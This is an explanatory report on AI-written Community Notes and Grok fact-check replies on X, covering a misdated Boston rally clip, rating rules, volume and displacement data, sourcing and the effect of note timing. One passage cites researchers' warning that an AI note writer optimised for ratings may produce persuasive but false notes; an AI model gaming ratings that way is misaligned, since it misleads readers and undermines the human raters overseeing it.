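# Can public information absorb large volumes of AI-written fact-checks and context without losing trust?

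## What is AI-written context, and what does trusting it mean?

AI-written context is short text in which an AI system corrects, explains or adds sources to someone else's claim. On social media it takes two main forms. Community Notes are brief annotations that volunteers propose and rate on X, formerly Twitter, and since September 2025 X has let automated accounts propose them too. Chatbot verdicts are public replies by chatbots, such as X's Grok, to users who ask whether a post is true. Both are now common. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by members of the X team that runs Community Notes, reports that a single AI note writer produced about half of the notes X showed to everyone in June 2026.

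Most of the evidence comes from X, because X publishes its notes and ratings. Meta and TikTok have similar programmes, but their users and rules differ, so findings about X may not apply to them.

### One clip, two answers

On 18 October 2025 the American news channel MSNBC aired aerial footage of a packed "No Kings" rally on Boston Common, one of many anti-Trump protests that day. After a clip went up on X, an AI note writer named Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a Community Note that wrongly dated the video to 2017. PolitiFact (2025) confirmed that the footage was from the 2025 rally by finding the broadcast through a television monitoring service and matching it to similar views that four Boston-area stations had shown the same day. Grok also gave the wrong date in more than one reply to users.

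X showed the note only to enrolled contributors, with the label "Not shown on X. Needs ratings", which Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) transcribed from a screenshot. Accounts on X posted screenshots of the note as proof that MSNBC had committed fraud, and Senator Ted Cruz asked why Democrats were sending around an old video. The BBC's verification team, quoted in The Alaska Current (2025), found that the note's three links concerned 2017 protests in Boston and did not support the claim about the footage. The team judged that Grok's error appeared to come from this unapproved note. Grok later corrected itself, as CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) recounts, and Cruz's post disappeared.

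In *World's First AI Community Note*, the developer nathanpmyoung describes the bot behind the first AI-written note that raters approved. When enough contributors request a note on a post, X passes the post to the bot, which sends it to Perplexity, an AI search service, and gets back a summary with citations. A second model drafts a note of under 280 characters, then opens the linked page to check that the text there supports the draft, since language models are prone to inventing links. A final filter drops notes on jokes, notes that mostly agree with the post, and notes claiming that something did not happen. It was hard to stop the bot from denying events after it had seen only a small part of the news.

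Any note that survives goes back to X and enters the same pool as notes written by people. Purple text on the rating form marks it as AI-written. If enough raters with sufficiently different views find it helpful, everyone sees it under the post.

The chatbot route has fewer steps. A user types "@grok is this true?" under a post, and Grok answers publicly in the thread, without a human rating the answer first. Demand is large. In a working paper summarised in Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 447,083 posts that tagged Grok to request a fact-check between March and September 2025.

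The two routes also affect each other. X treats "@grok is this true?" as a sign that a post may need a note, and uses it to choose which posts to offer AI note writers. In Boston, the influence seems to have gone the other way, with a draft note shaping the chatbot's answers. The rating step worked as designed, in that X never showed the false note under the clip. But raters control only what X displays, and the draft spread through screenshots and, apparently, the chatbot. It is unclear how often this happens. Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, told CJR it was the first case she could remember of a false note spreading by screenshot before raters had finished with it.

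### From Birdwatch to AI note writers

Twitter launched the programme as a pilot called Birdwatch on 25 January 2021. Rappler's *Twitter's Birdwatch forum lets users add context to misleading posts* reported that the notes could at first be read only on a separate site, open to users in the United States. In early October 2022, Twitter began showing notes under posts to users across the country, according to Poynter (2022). Elon Musk bought the company that month, endorsed the tool, and had it renamed Community Notes in November.

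This was one company's experiment until 7 January 2025, when Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with user-written notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's notes use the same open-source algorithm as X's (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*). In *Community Notes*, Meta explains the change by saying it does not think it should be the arbiter of truth. TikTok has since added a version called Footnotes.

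X announced its interface for AI note writers on 1 July 2025. The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) quoted the slogan, "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge". Outside developers could connect their own bots, and each bot would have to write practice notes before raters saw any of its work. X admitted the first bot on 2 September.

To decide whether to admit a bot, X examines its 50 most recent practice notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier that screens for abuse. Another model predicts whether people will find the notes helpful, based on whether each note addresses the post's claim and avoids opinion. None of these checks directly tests whether a note is true, which is left to the raters and to any checks the developer has built into the bot.

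In February 2026 X began letting people and AI write a note together through a feature called Collaborative Notes. A contributor asks for a note, Grok drafts it, and contributors then improve it through ratings and suggestions (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026).

### What the raters decide

Every note, whoever wrote it, is displayed, rejected or undecided. A displayed note ("Currently Rated Helpful" on X) is one that raters found helpful, and everyone sees it under the post. A rejected note ("Currently Rated Not Helpful") is one they found unhelpful. An undecided note ("Needs More Ratings") has drawn too few ratings or too little agreement for a verdict. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed and five to be rejected, according to Miller and colleagues. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk.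 It may not survive AI* put the share of notes that are never published at roughly 90%, before AI note writers had any real effect on the numbers.

Whether a note is shown depends on bridging, which favors notes that raters who usually disagree both find helpful. The algorithm infers who usually disagrees from their ratings of earlier notes, so nobody has to declare a party. A simple majority is not enough, as MediaPost's *Birdwatch, Twitter's Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Feature, Now Available To All U.S. Users* explained. In a hypothetical case, two hundred "helpful" ratings from people who always rate alike can count for less than thirty from people who rarely do.

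Under the rule, correct notes can stay undecided for as long as one camp declines to rate them helpful. This happened during the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026, when posts on X spread the verifiably false claim that a late update of 24,000 ballots contained no votes for one candidate, Spencer Pratt. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, counted about fifty notes that tried to correct the claim. X displayed none of them because the raters could not agree.

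A note's status can also change after raters approve it. CJR's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a case in which raters approved a note on a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy roughly three hours after the story was posted. The account that posted the story then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later the note's status was undecided again.

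So raters certify only that people of differing views found a note helpful. Such notes should often be accurate, since a slanted or careless note will usually put off one side. But being rated helpful is different from being accurate, and much of the argument over AI note writers is about how far the two can diverge.

### Three things called trust

When people ask whether AI-written context is eroding trust, they can mean at least three kinds of trust. The first is trust in a particular correction, the belief that a given note or Grok reply is right. The second is trust in the system that produces corrections, the expectation that they will usually be right. Most readers rely on this second kind because few of them open the links. The third is trust in accurate information generally, the readiness to believe true reports from any source.

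The Boston clip involved all three. People who passed the screenshot around believed one note. Many of them presumably believed it because it looked like a Community Note and they trusted that system, which had not approved it. They also stopped believing a genuine broadcast. These attitudes can vary independently. Rubinson observed that people who are sceptical of fact-checkers tend to treat Community Notes as fairly reliable, so the same reader can trust one source of corrections a lot and another very little.

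More trust is not automatically better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is well-grounded only if the one trusted is trustworthy, but it can be justified even when it turns out to be misplaced. Someone who has read fifty sound notes has decent reasons to believe the fifty-first, but is misled if it is false.

The goal is what automation researchers call calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the source is. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people rely on machines, that trust most strongly guides whether people rely on a system when it is too complex to understand fully. A reader who sees a note while scrolling is in that position, with no time to redo the research.

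Suppose a reader who cannot tell good notes from bad starts accepting fifty more of them than before. If the source is right nine times in ten, the reader gains 45 true beliefs and 5 false ones. If it is right four times in ten, the reader gains 20 true beliefs and 30 false ones. So when a survey finds that trust in AI fact-checks is rising, we cannot tell whether that is good news without also measuring how accurate the fact-checks are.

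Two more terms matter for the third kind of trust. Discernment is how much more people believe true claims than false ones. General scepticism is lower belief in all claims, including true ones. Suppose a reader believes 70% of the true posts they see and 40% of the false ones, a gap of 30 points. If corrections cut belief in the false posts to 20% and don't affect belief in the true ones, the gap widens to 50 points. If corrections lower both figures by 20 points, the gap stays at 30, and the reader falls for fewer falsehoods but also dismisses more true posts. An experiment that measured only belief in false posts would find the same 20-point drop in both cases.

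### The dispute over who drafts

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written by academics and members of X's Community Notes team, makes the fullest case for AI note writers. It argues that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, and that who drafts them matters little. Professional fact-checking is slow and limited in scale, and large parts of the public distrust it. Volunteer notes solved some of the trust problem but still depend on somebody having the time to write them. If AI systems draft notes and only humans rate them, with human and AI notes competing in one pool under the same bridging rule, the supply of notes grows while the authority stays with human raters. The ratings can also serve as training data to improve the drafts.

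Li and colleagues warn that a model that learns to win high ratings may write notes that are persuasive and neutral in tone but false. They also warn that human writers may lose interest once AI covers most posts, that notes may all become bland and inoffensive, and that raters may get more drafts than they can handle. They treat these as research problems and propose remedies such as AI tools that help raters check a note's claims.

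The opposing argument is that volume, errors and AI authorship wear down the legitimacy that a human community gave the system. Alexios Mantzarlis, who wrote the Indicator piece and was the founding director of the International Fact-Checking Network, an association of professional fact-checkers, bases his case on incentives. He and two co-authors compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the threshold for display with those whose first note scored just below it, and found that publication made them 5% more likely to write again. AI accounts can write notes but cannot rate them, so each AI draft needs attention from raters who already have a backlog. If fewer human notes get through as a result, fewer volunteers will stay. This is plausible but so far a forecast, and the decline in active writers that Mantzarlis documents began before X admitted any AI note writer.

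By May 2026 the complaint had widened. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* describes a programme that had promised to broaden the range of voices but now relied on a handful of accounts for half of the notes it displayed. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge, replied that the rising number of displayed AI notes proved that users find them worthwhile. The number is weaker evidence than that, because it rises when bots propose more notes as well as when raters like them more.

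Professional fact-checkers, who have their own stake in the outcome, fall somewhere in between. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 of them for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, almost all before the first AI note writer launched. The fact-checkers liked the idea of AI that drafts quickly and finds existing fact-checks. They worried that it would invent sources, miss local context, and write fluent text that was wrong, and many wanted a human to make the final decision.

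X can answer that people already oversee AI-written notes by rating them. But the fact-checkers also had doubts about the raters, whom several described as anonymous, self-selected, sometimes partisan and working to no common standard. Whether these raters provide oversight depends mainly on whether they catch errors in polished drafts and whether enough of them take part, both of which can be measured. Li and colleagues' defence of AI-written notes rests entirely on human raters, so it doesn't cover chatbot verdicts such as Grok's replies, which nobody rates before the public reads them.

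## How much AI-written context is there, and does it replace human work?

In September 2025, the month X admitted its first AI note writer, AI accounts proposed 93 Community Notes and people proposed nearly 60,000. By February 2026, AI accounts were writing more than 8,000 a month, and by May they wrote half of the notes X displayed. Requests for chatbot verdicts are far more numerous, though few people see each answer. It is harder to tell whether AI-written context adds to the work of volunteers and journalists or replaces it.

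### The growth of AI notes on X

The early counts come from *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes European-style rules on content moderation. The study uses X's public data, which labels every account that joined through the AI interface. Between September 2025 and 23 March 2026, 24 of these accounts wrote 31,464 of 423,915 notes, or 7.4%. Their monthly output rose from 93 notes in September to 1,656 in October and 8,109 in February. They wrote 7,901 in about the first three weeks of March, so the pace was still rising.

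AI accounts wrote a larger share of displayed notes than of proposed ones, because raters approved AI notes about twice as often as human ones.

| Period | AI share of proposed notes | AI share of displayed notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.2% | | Purnell |
| November 2025 | 3.7% | 5–10% (eight accounts) | Purnell; CJR |
| December 2025 | 5.6% | about 11% | Purnell; Indicator |
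| January 2026 | 9.9% | about 18% (first weeks) | Purnell; Indicator |
| 1–23 March 2026 | 12.7% | | Purnell |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | | 50.3% (eight accounts) | Indicator |
| 2–29 June 2026 | 41% (Community Writer only) | 52% (Community Writer only) | Miller and colleagues |

The June row leaves out every AI writer except X's own Community Writer, so the full AI share was higher. Miller and colleagues also report that 41% of posts with a displayed note had none by an AI, so 59% had at least one. The steepest growth came in the spring, after Purnell's data end. The current level is more than five times the 7.4% figure.

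A handful of accounts could do this because X gives AI accounts with high hit rates large daily quotas. An account's hit rate is its displayed notes minus its rejected notes, divided by all its recent notes. An account with a 10% hit rate can write 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% hit rate can write the maximum of 500. At 500 a day, an account would write 15,000 notes a month, about a quarter of what all human volunteers wrote in a typical month of Purnell's data. Over those seven months, seven AI accounts each wrote more than 2,000 notes, and only one human account wrote more than 1,000.

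The totals are still small for a platform of X's size. In June, the largest feed that X offers to AI writers held about 24,400 posts a day. Based on Miller and colleagues' breakdown, the Community Writer proposed notes on about 1,400 posts a day, and raters approved notes on about 130 of them. Indicator counted nearly 61,000 displayed notes by human and AI writers between September 2025 and May 2026, or roughly 230 a day worldwide. When AI accounts write half of the displayed notes, the public sees a little over a hundred short AI-written notes a day.

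Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and contributors then revise, are neither wholly AI-written nor wholly human-written. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies them as joint work by people and AI, and Miller and colleagues leave them out of their June figures. If they become common, it will be harder to measure what share of notes AI writes.

### Requests for chatbot verdicts

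Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 447,083 posts tagging Grok, and also made a broader count that includes other wordings and Perplexity's bot on X. An earlier version of their paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, put the broader total at 1,671,841 English-language requests between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The newest version puts it at 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check? True!*. Either count comes to around 200,000 requests a month, more than three times the number of notes people were proposing in all languages.

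The demand seems to have held up since. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies to posts in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". The sample contained 47,899 queries, which implies about 240,000 a month from those four phrases alone. But some people tag Grok to mock the person who posted, not to get an answer. The model they used to sort the queries classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question, and excluding those leaves about 180,000 a month. Later counts may be hard to compare with these, because X has since begun limiting Grok's answers to paying subscribers when demand is high.

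*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) draws on a random sample of 169,137 prompts and replies in all languages from Grok's first months on X, between 7 March and 28 May 2025. Most of the prompts were not in English, so English-language counts miss a lot of Grok's use. A language model classified 17.8% of the prompts as requests to verify a claim and another 36.6% as requests for information. The share asking for verification is more than twice the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues found, probably in part because the two teams defined the category differently.

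Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. In their sample, 76.8% of users had asked only once, which they describe as widespread but shallow adoption. The true share of one-time users must be lower, because some of those users will have asked again outside the sample.

Grok answers can outnumber displayed notes and still reach fewer people. Wack and Warren's sample contained about thirty Grok answers for every post with a displayed note. But X shows a displayed note to everyone who sees the post, while a Grok reply sits in the thread below it, so a single note on a popular post could easily have more readers than all thirty answers.

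### Meta and TikTok

Other platforms share much less data with outsiders. Meta publishes a page with links to about forty notes displayed in the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, found a larger data feed behind that page and used it to collect 6,519 notes displayed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November 2026. Meta told him that its programme publishes an average of 240 notes a day. So Meta already has about as many notes in the United States as X had worldwide in the months to May.

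Nobody outside Meta can say how many of those notes AI wrote, if any. In March the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, said Meta had promised to publish data on a par with X's. The Board took this to include user enrolment records, which researchers use to identify AI accounts on X. Meta has not yet released these records and declined to discuss its plans with Mantzarlis. Bozkurt and colleagues note that TikTok has announced it will combine automated and human moderation in Footnotes, but the announcement includes no figures on volume.

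### Have AI notes displaced human ones?

Purnell concludes that AI writing added to human work and did not appear to displace it. Human contributors wrote about 60,000 notes a month in the autumn and nearly 70,000 in January and February. Purnell's low figure of 54,000 covers only part of March, and at the same daily rate the full month would have passed 70,000. Human output therefore rose while AI accounts went from writing almost none of the notes to over a tenth of them. The exact levels are less certain than the direction, because the monthly human figures add up to about 440,000 but the study elsewhere gives a human total of 392,451.

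These numbers rule out a collapse in human writing before spring 2026, but not displacement, since nobody knows how many notes people would have written without the bots. The winter may have had more misleading posts to correct. The series also includes no months before the first AI writer arrived, and it ends just before AI accounts' share of displayed notes rose from about a fifth to half. It counts notes, so it would look the same if fewer volunteers were each writing more.

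Over a longer period, Miller and colleagues find that the daily average of displayed notes rose 86%, from the four weeks to 1 September 2025, before any AI writer joined, to the four weeks to 20 September 2026. They present this as growth that AI writers have supported, and most of it probably is. But their figures suggest that the number written by people fell. Suppose X displayed 100 notes a day at the start, all by people, and 186 at the end. If the Community Writer still had the 52% share it had in June, it wrote about 97 of those 186, which leaves 89 for everyone else, including the other AI writers. On that assumption, displayed notes by people fell by at least a tenth.

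A fall of that size could have happened without any bots, or because raters had more AI notes to choose from, and the before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two. Indicator reports that the share of volunteers' notes reaching display had already fallen from 13.1% in March 2024 to as low as 8.2% in May 2025, four months before the first AI writer.

Miller and colleagues also argue that AI and human writers complement each other. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no human note proposed and 30% had no AI note proposed. They infer from the 42% that human contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write an alternative. But a volunteer who would have written a note if a bot hadn't done so first has been displaced. The 42% must also include posts that no volunteer would ever have reached, and we can't tell from the figure how many. Readers gain if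 displaced volunteers move on to posts that no bot has touched, but if they find less and less to do and stop logging in, the programme loses writers and perhaps also raters.

The 30% is easier to interpret. People still write displayed notes on many posts where no AI writer proposes a note. According to Miller and colleagues, human notes often do well on topics that change quickly or require nuance.

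### Did Grok draw people away from Community Notes?

The evidence that AI replaces human work is mostly about Grok, which arrived six months before the first AI note writer. In a working paper that Indicator summarised, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected the trend in participation from the three months before Grok's launch forward to estimate what would have happened without the chatbot. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all declined by statistically significant amounts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also saw a substantial fall in proposed notes. They speculate that chatbots may be more of a substitute for Community Notes than a complement, but say their data do not show a causal effect.

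Comparing participation with a projected trend can't separate Grok's effect from other changes in the same months, because users across X could tag Grok from 7 March 2025, leaving no comparable group without it. The baseline is also unusual because it includes January 2025, when Meta's announcement that it was dropping fact-checkers put Community Notes in the news. If that attracted volunteers who soon lost interest, participation would have fallen below the projection even without Grok.

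The programme was also losing people before anyone could tag Grok, so Grok may have sped up the decline but can't have started it. Indicator reports that between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note in each month of 2024, and that the number mostly declined in 2025. Of the people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

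Indicator found that the number of monthly authors fell by 8.4% as the programme contracted in 2025, while the average number writing in Japanese grew by 8%. Grok's arrival alone cannot explain both changes unless Japanese users adopted the chatbot much less than others did. Local differences in who volunteers, and in how often their notes are displayed, seem at least as likely an explanation. Japanese contributors are far more likely than average to have their notes rated helpful, and Mantzarlis's research suggests that getting a first note published makes a volunteer slightly more likely to continue.

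Bobek and colleagues studied individual posts and reached a different conclusion from Zhou and Hou. The posts that people ask Grok about overlap little with the posts that get notes, and the overlap is mostly on widely seen posts where people want something verified. Grok usually answers before a note appears, and its answers do not predict whether correction activity follows. They conclude that Grok complements Community Notes early on and does not replace it. Both findings could be true, because a chatbot might have no effect on whether a particular post gets a note and still persuade some users that they needn't take part in the notes programme. A comparison between posts would miss this loss of contributors, which would lower the supply of notes for all posts alike.

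Grok has plausibly drawn some casual users away from requesting and rating notes, and there is weaker evidence that AI note writers have discouraged people from writing them. No one has published a comparison that isolates either effect.

### Where the facts come from

Note writers, human or AI, need sources that have already established the facts. In Purnell's data, every AI note cites at least one link, against 87.8% of human notes, and AI notes average 2.2 links against 1.4. The ten sites that AI writers cite most include Reuters, the BBC, Snopes, Al Jazeera, the New York Times and Fox News. Those six account for nearly 12% of about 67,700 links, and AP, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact also appear often. No news organisation is among the ten sites that human writers cite most. X's help pages and a service that detects cryptocurrency scams rank high on that list because volunteers spend a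 lot of time flagging scams.

AI writers cite X and Wikipedia more than any other sites, including those of newsrooms, so AI notes don't rely mainly on direct links to journalism. But counting links probably understates how much the notes depend on journalism, because much of the information about news events in Wikipedia articles and X posts comes from reporters.

This dependence predates AI note writers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label a large set of notes by topic and source, and found that notes cite fact-checking organisations up to five times more often than earlier research had reported. Notes on posts in a wider misinformation narrative were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. The paper concluded that successful community moderation relies on professional fact-checking.

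AI note writers may depend on reporters even more than volunteers do, because they often can't read the original sources. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes DiResta's own AI note writer, which looks for requests about American elections and drafts corrections for her to approve. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and an election official may explain a suspicious-looking video in a Facebook post that a person can read but the bot often can't. The bot then has to wait until a local reporter or fact-checker publishes the information somewhere it can reach. Officials who know the answer are also busy running the election on election day, when rumours spread fastest.

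The Community Writer has better access because it can search all public posts on X, but it still does not propose a note when it can't find adequate sources. More AI capacity does not produce more notes about claims that nobody has looked into.

Chatbot verdicts draw on other people's work less visibly. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers included a named source or a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. The person asking often can't tell whose reporting, if any, the answer relies on.

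Purnell estimates that AI notes potentially saved between $577,000 and $3.4 million of professional fact-checking labour over the seven months, or roughly $100 to $600 for each displayed AI note. That is a reasonable way to price the writing of a correction. But when a note cites Snopes or AFP, somebody else has already paid for the expensive part of the labour. If those newsrooms shrank, the bots would have less to cite and the savings would shrink too.

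Many of the fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed want AI as an assistant, with a human making the final decision. They already use it to transcribe recordings, summarise documents, gather evidence and spot claims that somebody has already checked. For Community Notes, they also saw promise in AI that combines several contributors' attempts into one balanced overview, so that readers get at least some context.

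They also doubted that volunteers could take over their jobs. One interviewee rejected the idea of "a one-in, one-out system" in which notes replace fact-checkers. They thought volunteers were good at quick, uncontroversial corrections, but that professionals should handle difficult claims and those where a mistake could do serious harm. Some also use Community Notes to see which rumours are spreading. Based on these interviews, Bozkurt and colleagues outline a system in which AI sorts the posts that users flag, volunteers add quick context with AI help, and professionals investigate the rest, with financial support from the platforms. People whose jobs are at stake could be expected to favour such a system, but it fits the evidence on which sources notes cite.

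Meta came closer to a direct replacement when it dropped its American fact-checking partners and turned to Community Notes. The company says its notes now label twice as many posts a day as the old programme did, but they are largely different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found a note on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of AFP, the French news agency, had fact-checked since April 2025. On X, where volunteers and bots both write notes, 20.5% of the posts that AFP checked had a displayed note.

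## What is gained when corrections come sooner and reach more posts?

AI note writers could put notes on more of the posts that now go uncorrected. The argument for them is that if AI drafts more notes, raters will approve more, and if it drafts them faster, X will show them earlier, while people are still sharing the post. More people would then see a correction in time, and fewer would be misled. Researchers have measured the effects of notes fairly well once they appear, but they know much less about whether AI makes notes appear sooner.

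### From more drafts to more displayed notes

Drafting notes is now easier than getting them approved. In June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts in the largest feed that X offers to AI writers. Its own filters, mostly models that predict whether raters will like a note, rejected most of the drafts. It submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and raters approved notes on 946.

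Laprevotte (2026) argues in *Needs More Ratings* that choosing which notes to display has become the main bottleneck. X displayed 10.7% of the 857,256 notes that people and AI proposed between November 2025 and August 2026, about the same share as before AI note writers arrived. The extra drafts therefore seem to become displayed notes at the usual rate, but more drafts won't help a post on which raters keep disagreeing.

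AI writers can also reach most of the posts that volunteers think are worth correcting. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which X displayed a human-written note. The Community Writer skips posts that seem unlikely to get an approved note, which reduces its coverage to 55.8%.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2% of notes displayed between December 2022 and June 2024 later disappeared from view. Ratings surge once a note is public, and raters who usually disagree with its author increasingly vote it down. Notes on health, politics and posts by influential accounts were the most likely to disappear.

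### What a displayed note does to a post

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts on which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023, recording reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The team compared each of these with a "synthetic control", an average of posts whose notes never went up, weighted to match the noted post's history until its note appeared. They estimated the note's effect as the gap between the two after that point.

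In the 48 hours after a note appeared, noted posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts than their controls, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views. As a check, the team repeated the analysis as if each note had gone up an hour earlier, and found no difference between noted posts and controls in that hour.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, found a larger effect. They used 237,180 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024, matched posts that had displayed notes with similar posts that had not, and compared how reposting changed in each group. Notes cut later reposts by 61.2% on average, and the reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth. An earlier version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*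 (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), gave the often-quoted figure of 62.0%.

Much of the difference between 46% and 61% comes from the periods studied. For the four months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, Chuai's team estimated reductions of 45.6% to 55.2%. In the 2024 version of its study, the team estimated an effect of about 25% in the programme's first two months and 70.5% by the twenty-first month.

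Both studies compare posts that raters treated differently, so the groups may also have differed in ways that weren't measured. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) came closer to an experiment by comparing 575 posts whose notes scored just above 0.40, the score at which X displays a note, with 711 whose notes scored just below it. It found that displaying a note cut reposts by 49.1%. In X's own randomised test during the pilot, notes made people 25–34% less likely to like or repost a post. All four methods gave the same direction and roughly the same size of effect, so it is hard to doubt that notes reduce sharing.

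The reduction seems to come from people's own choices, since X's published recommendation code does not demote posts that have notes. Chuai and colleagues found that left-leaning and right-leaning users cut their reposting equally, by just over 62%. Notes reduced reposting by 58.6% among people who had interacted with the post's author before and by 68.2% among those who had not, which suggests that a politician's loyal followers are less responsive to notes.

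Some authors also respond to a correction by deleting the post. In Renault's data, authors later deleted 15.8% of posts just above the display line, compared with 8.6% of those just below it. But corrections don't seem to change what authors post next, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

### Why the effect on the total is small

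All three teams found a much smaller reduction in a post's total reposts: 11.6% for Slaughter and colleagues, 14.9% for Chuai's team and 16.3% for Renault's. The reduction in the total is the reduction after the note multiplied by the share of reposts still to come when the note appears. Slaughter's figures imply that about a quarter of reposts came after the note, and 46.1% of a quarter is roughly 11.6%.

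In Renault's data, notes appeared an average of 15.5 hours after the post, by which time a typical post had already received almost 80% of its reposts. Views accumulated more slowly. Slaughter's figures imply that about 41% came after the note.

Slaughter and colleagues also sorted the noted posts into four groups by how quickly the note appeared:

| Time from post to note | Reduction in reposts after the note | Reduction in total reposts |
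|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Notes in the slowest group may even have revived old posts, which gained 13.6% more views and 27.0% more replies than their controls.

Lateness also helps explain a study that seemed to show that notes don't work. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) had only final repost and like counts for about 30,000 posts, so they compared posts from before and after X made notes public. After the American launch in October 2022, posts with approved notes received 35.5% fewer reposts, relative to posts whose notes raters had not approved. But posts that contributors had marked as *not* misleading, which displayed no note, received 39.5% fewer on the same comparison. Something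 else on the platform probably caused these declines, and the team found no evidence that the launch had reduced engagement with misinformation.

This is compatible with the later results. In those months notes took more than two days on average to appear, and each then had perhaps a 25% effect on later reposts. If a fifth of reposts were still to come when a note appeared, the effect on the total would be about 5%. The 95% confidence interval around the 35.5% estimate ran from 11.4% to 53.1%, so the study could easily have missed an effect that small.

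Chuai's team estimated that if every note in its data had appeared two hours after the post, notes would have reduced total reposts by 52.3% instead of 14.9%. The simulation covers only posts that got a note and assumes raters would have approved the same notes much earlier.

### Does AI get notes up sooner?

When the Community Writer and at least one other writer proposed notes on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. It was ahead of other AI writers on 95% of posts. Speed is a feature of the Community Writer more than of AI in general. In a field test by Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker, which Miller and colleagues cite, another AI writer was slower than human writers.

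Being first to propose a note removes only part of the delay. An AI writer can't act until users' requests bring a post into one of X's feeds. In the largest feed, a tenth of posts arrive within nine minutes of posting, but half are more than three hours old when they arrive. In the smallest feed, where demand for a note is strongest, the median age is about ten hours. Raters then have to approve the note. After that, by Laprevotte's estimate, X takes about 65 minutes to process the ratings and hold the note back before showing it.

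A note within two hours is possible but would be unusually quick. In the data from Chuai's team, which predate AI writers, the fastest note took about 1.2 hours and only 5.2% of notes appeared within four hours.

The 60% figure doesn't measure how old posts are when the Community Writer's notes go up, but views give a rough idea of the gain. In June, its notes made up 52% of displayed notes and received 55% of the views, or about 13% more views per note than other writers' notes. Miller and colleagues credit this modest advantage to speed, though it could also come from choosing more popular posts.

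Faster scoring could save more time. Using past ratings from X, Laprevotte tested a rule that displays a note once its ratings are stronger, on several measures, than those of at least five notes X had already displayed. For notes that both systems would display, the new rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster and an average of 9.3 hours faster. The average is higher because the rule avoided some very long waits. But the rule protects less against manipulation. If X added it to its current system, five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted displayed, up from 4.0%.

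### Two hours or twelve

Suppose a misleading post would get a million views if nobody corrected it, with 30% of them in the first 2 hours, 50% by 5 hours, 73% by 12 hours and 80% by 16 hours. The 5-hour and 16-hour figures are Renault's for reposts, and the other two come from a smooth curve through those points. Suppose also that a note cuts the views that come after it by 13.5%, as Slaughter and colleagues found.

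| | Note after 2 hours | Note after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Views before the note | 300,000 | 730,000 |
| Views with the note attached | 606,000 | 234,000 |
| Views prevented | 94,000 | 36,000 |

The earlier note reduces uncorrected views by 430,000, or 59%. The post gets only 58,000 fewer views. The other 372,000 views still happen, but with the note attached, so most of the benefit depends on whether people read the note and believe it.

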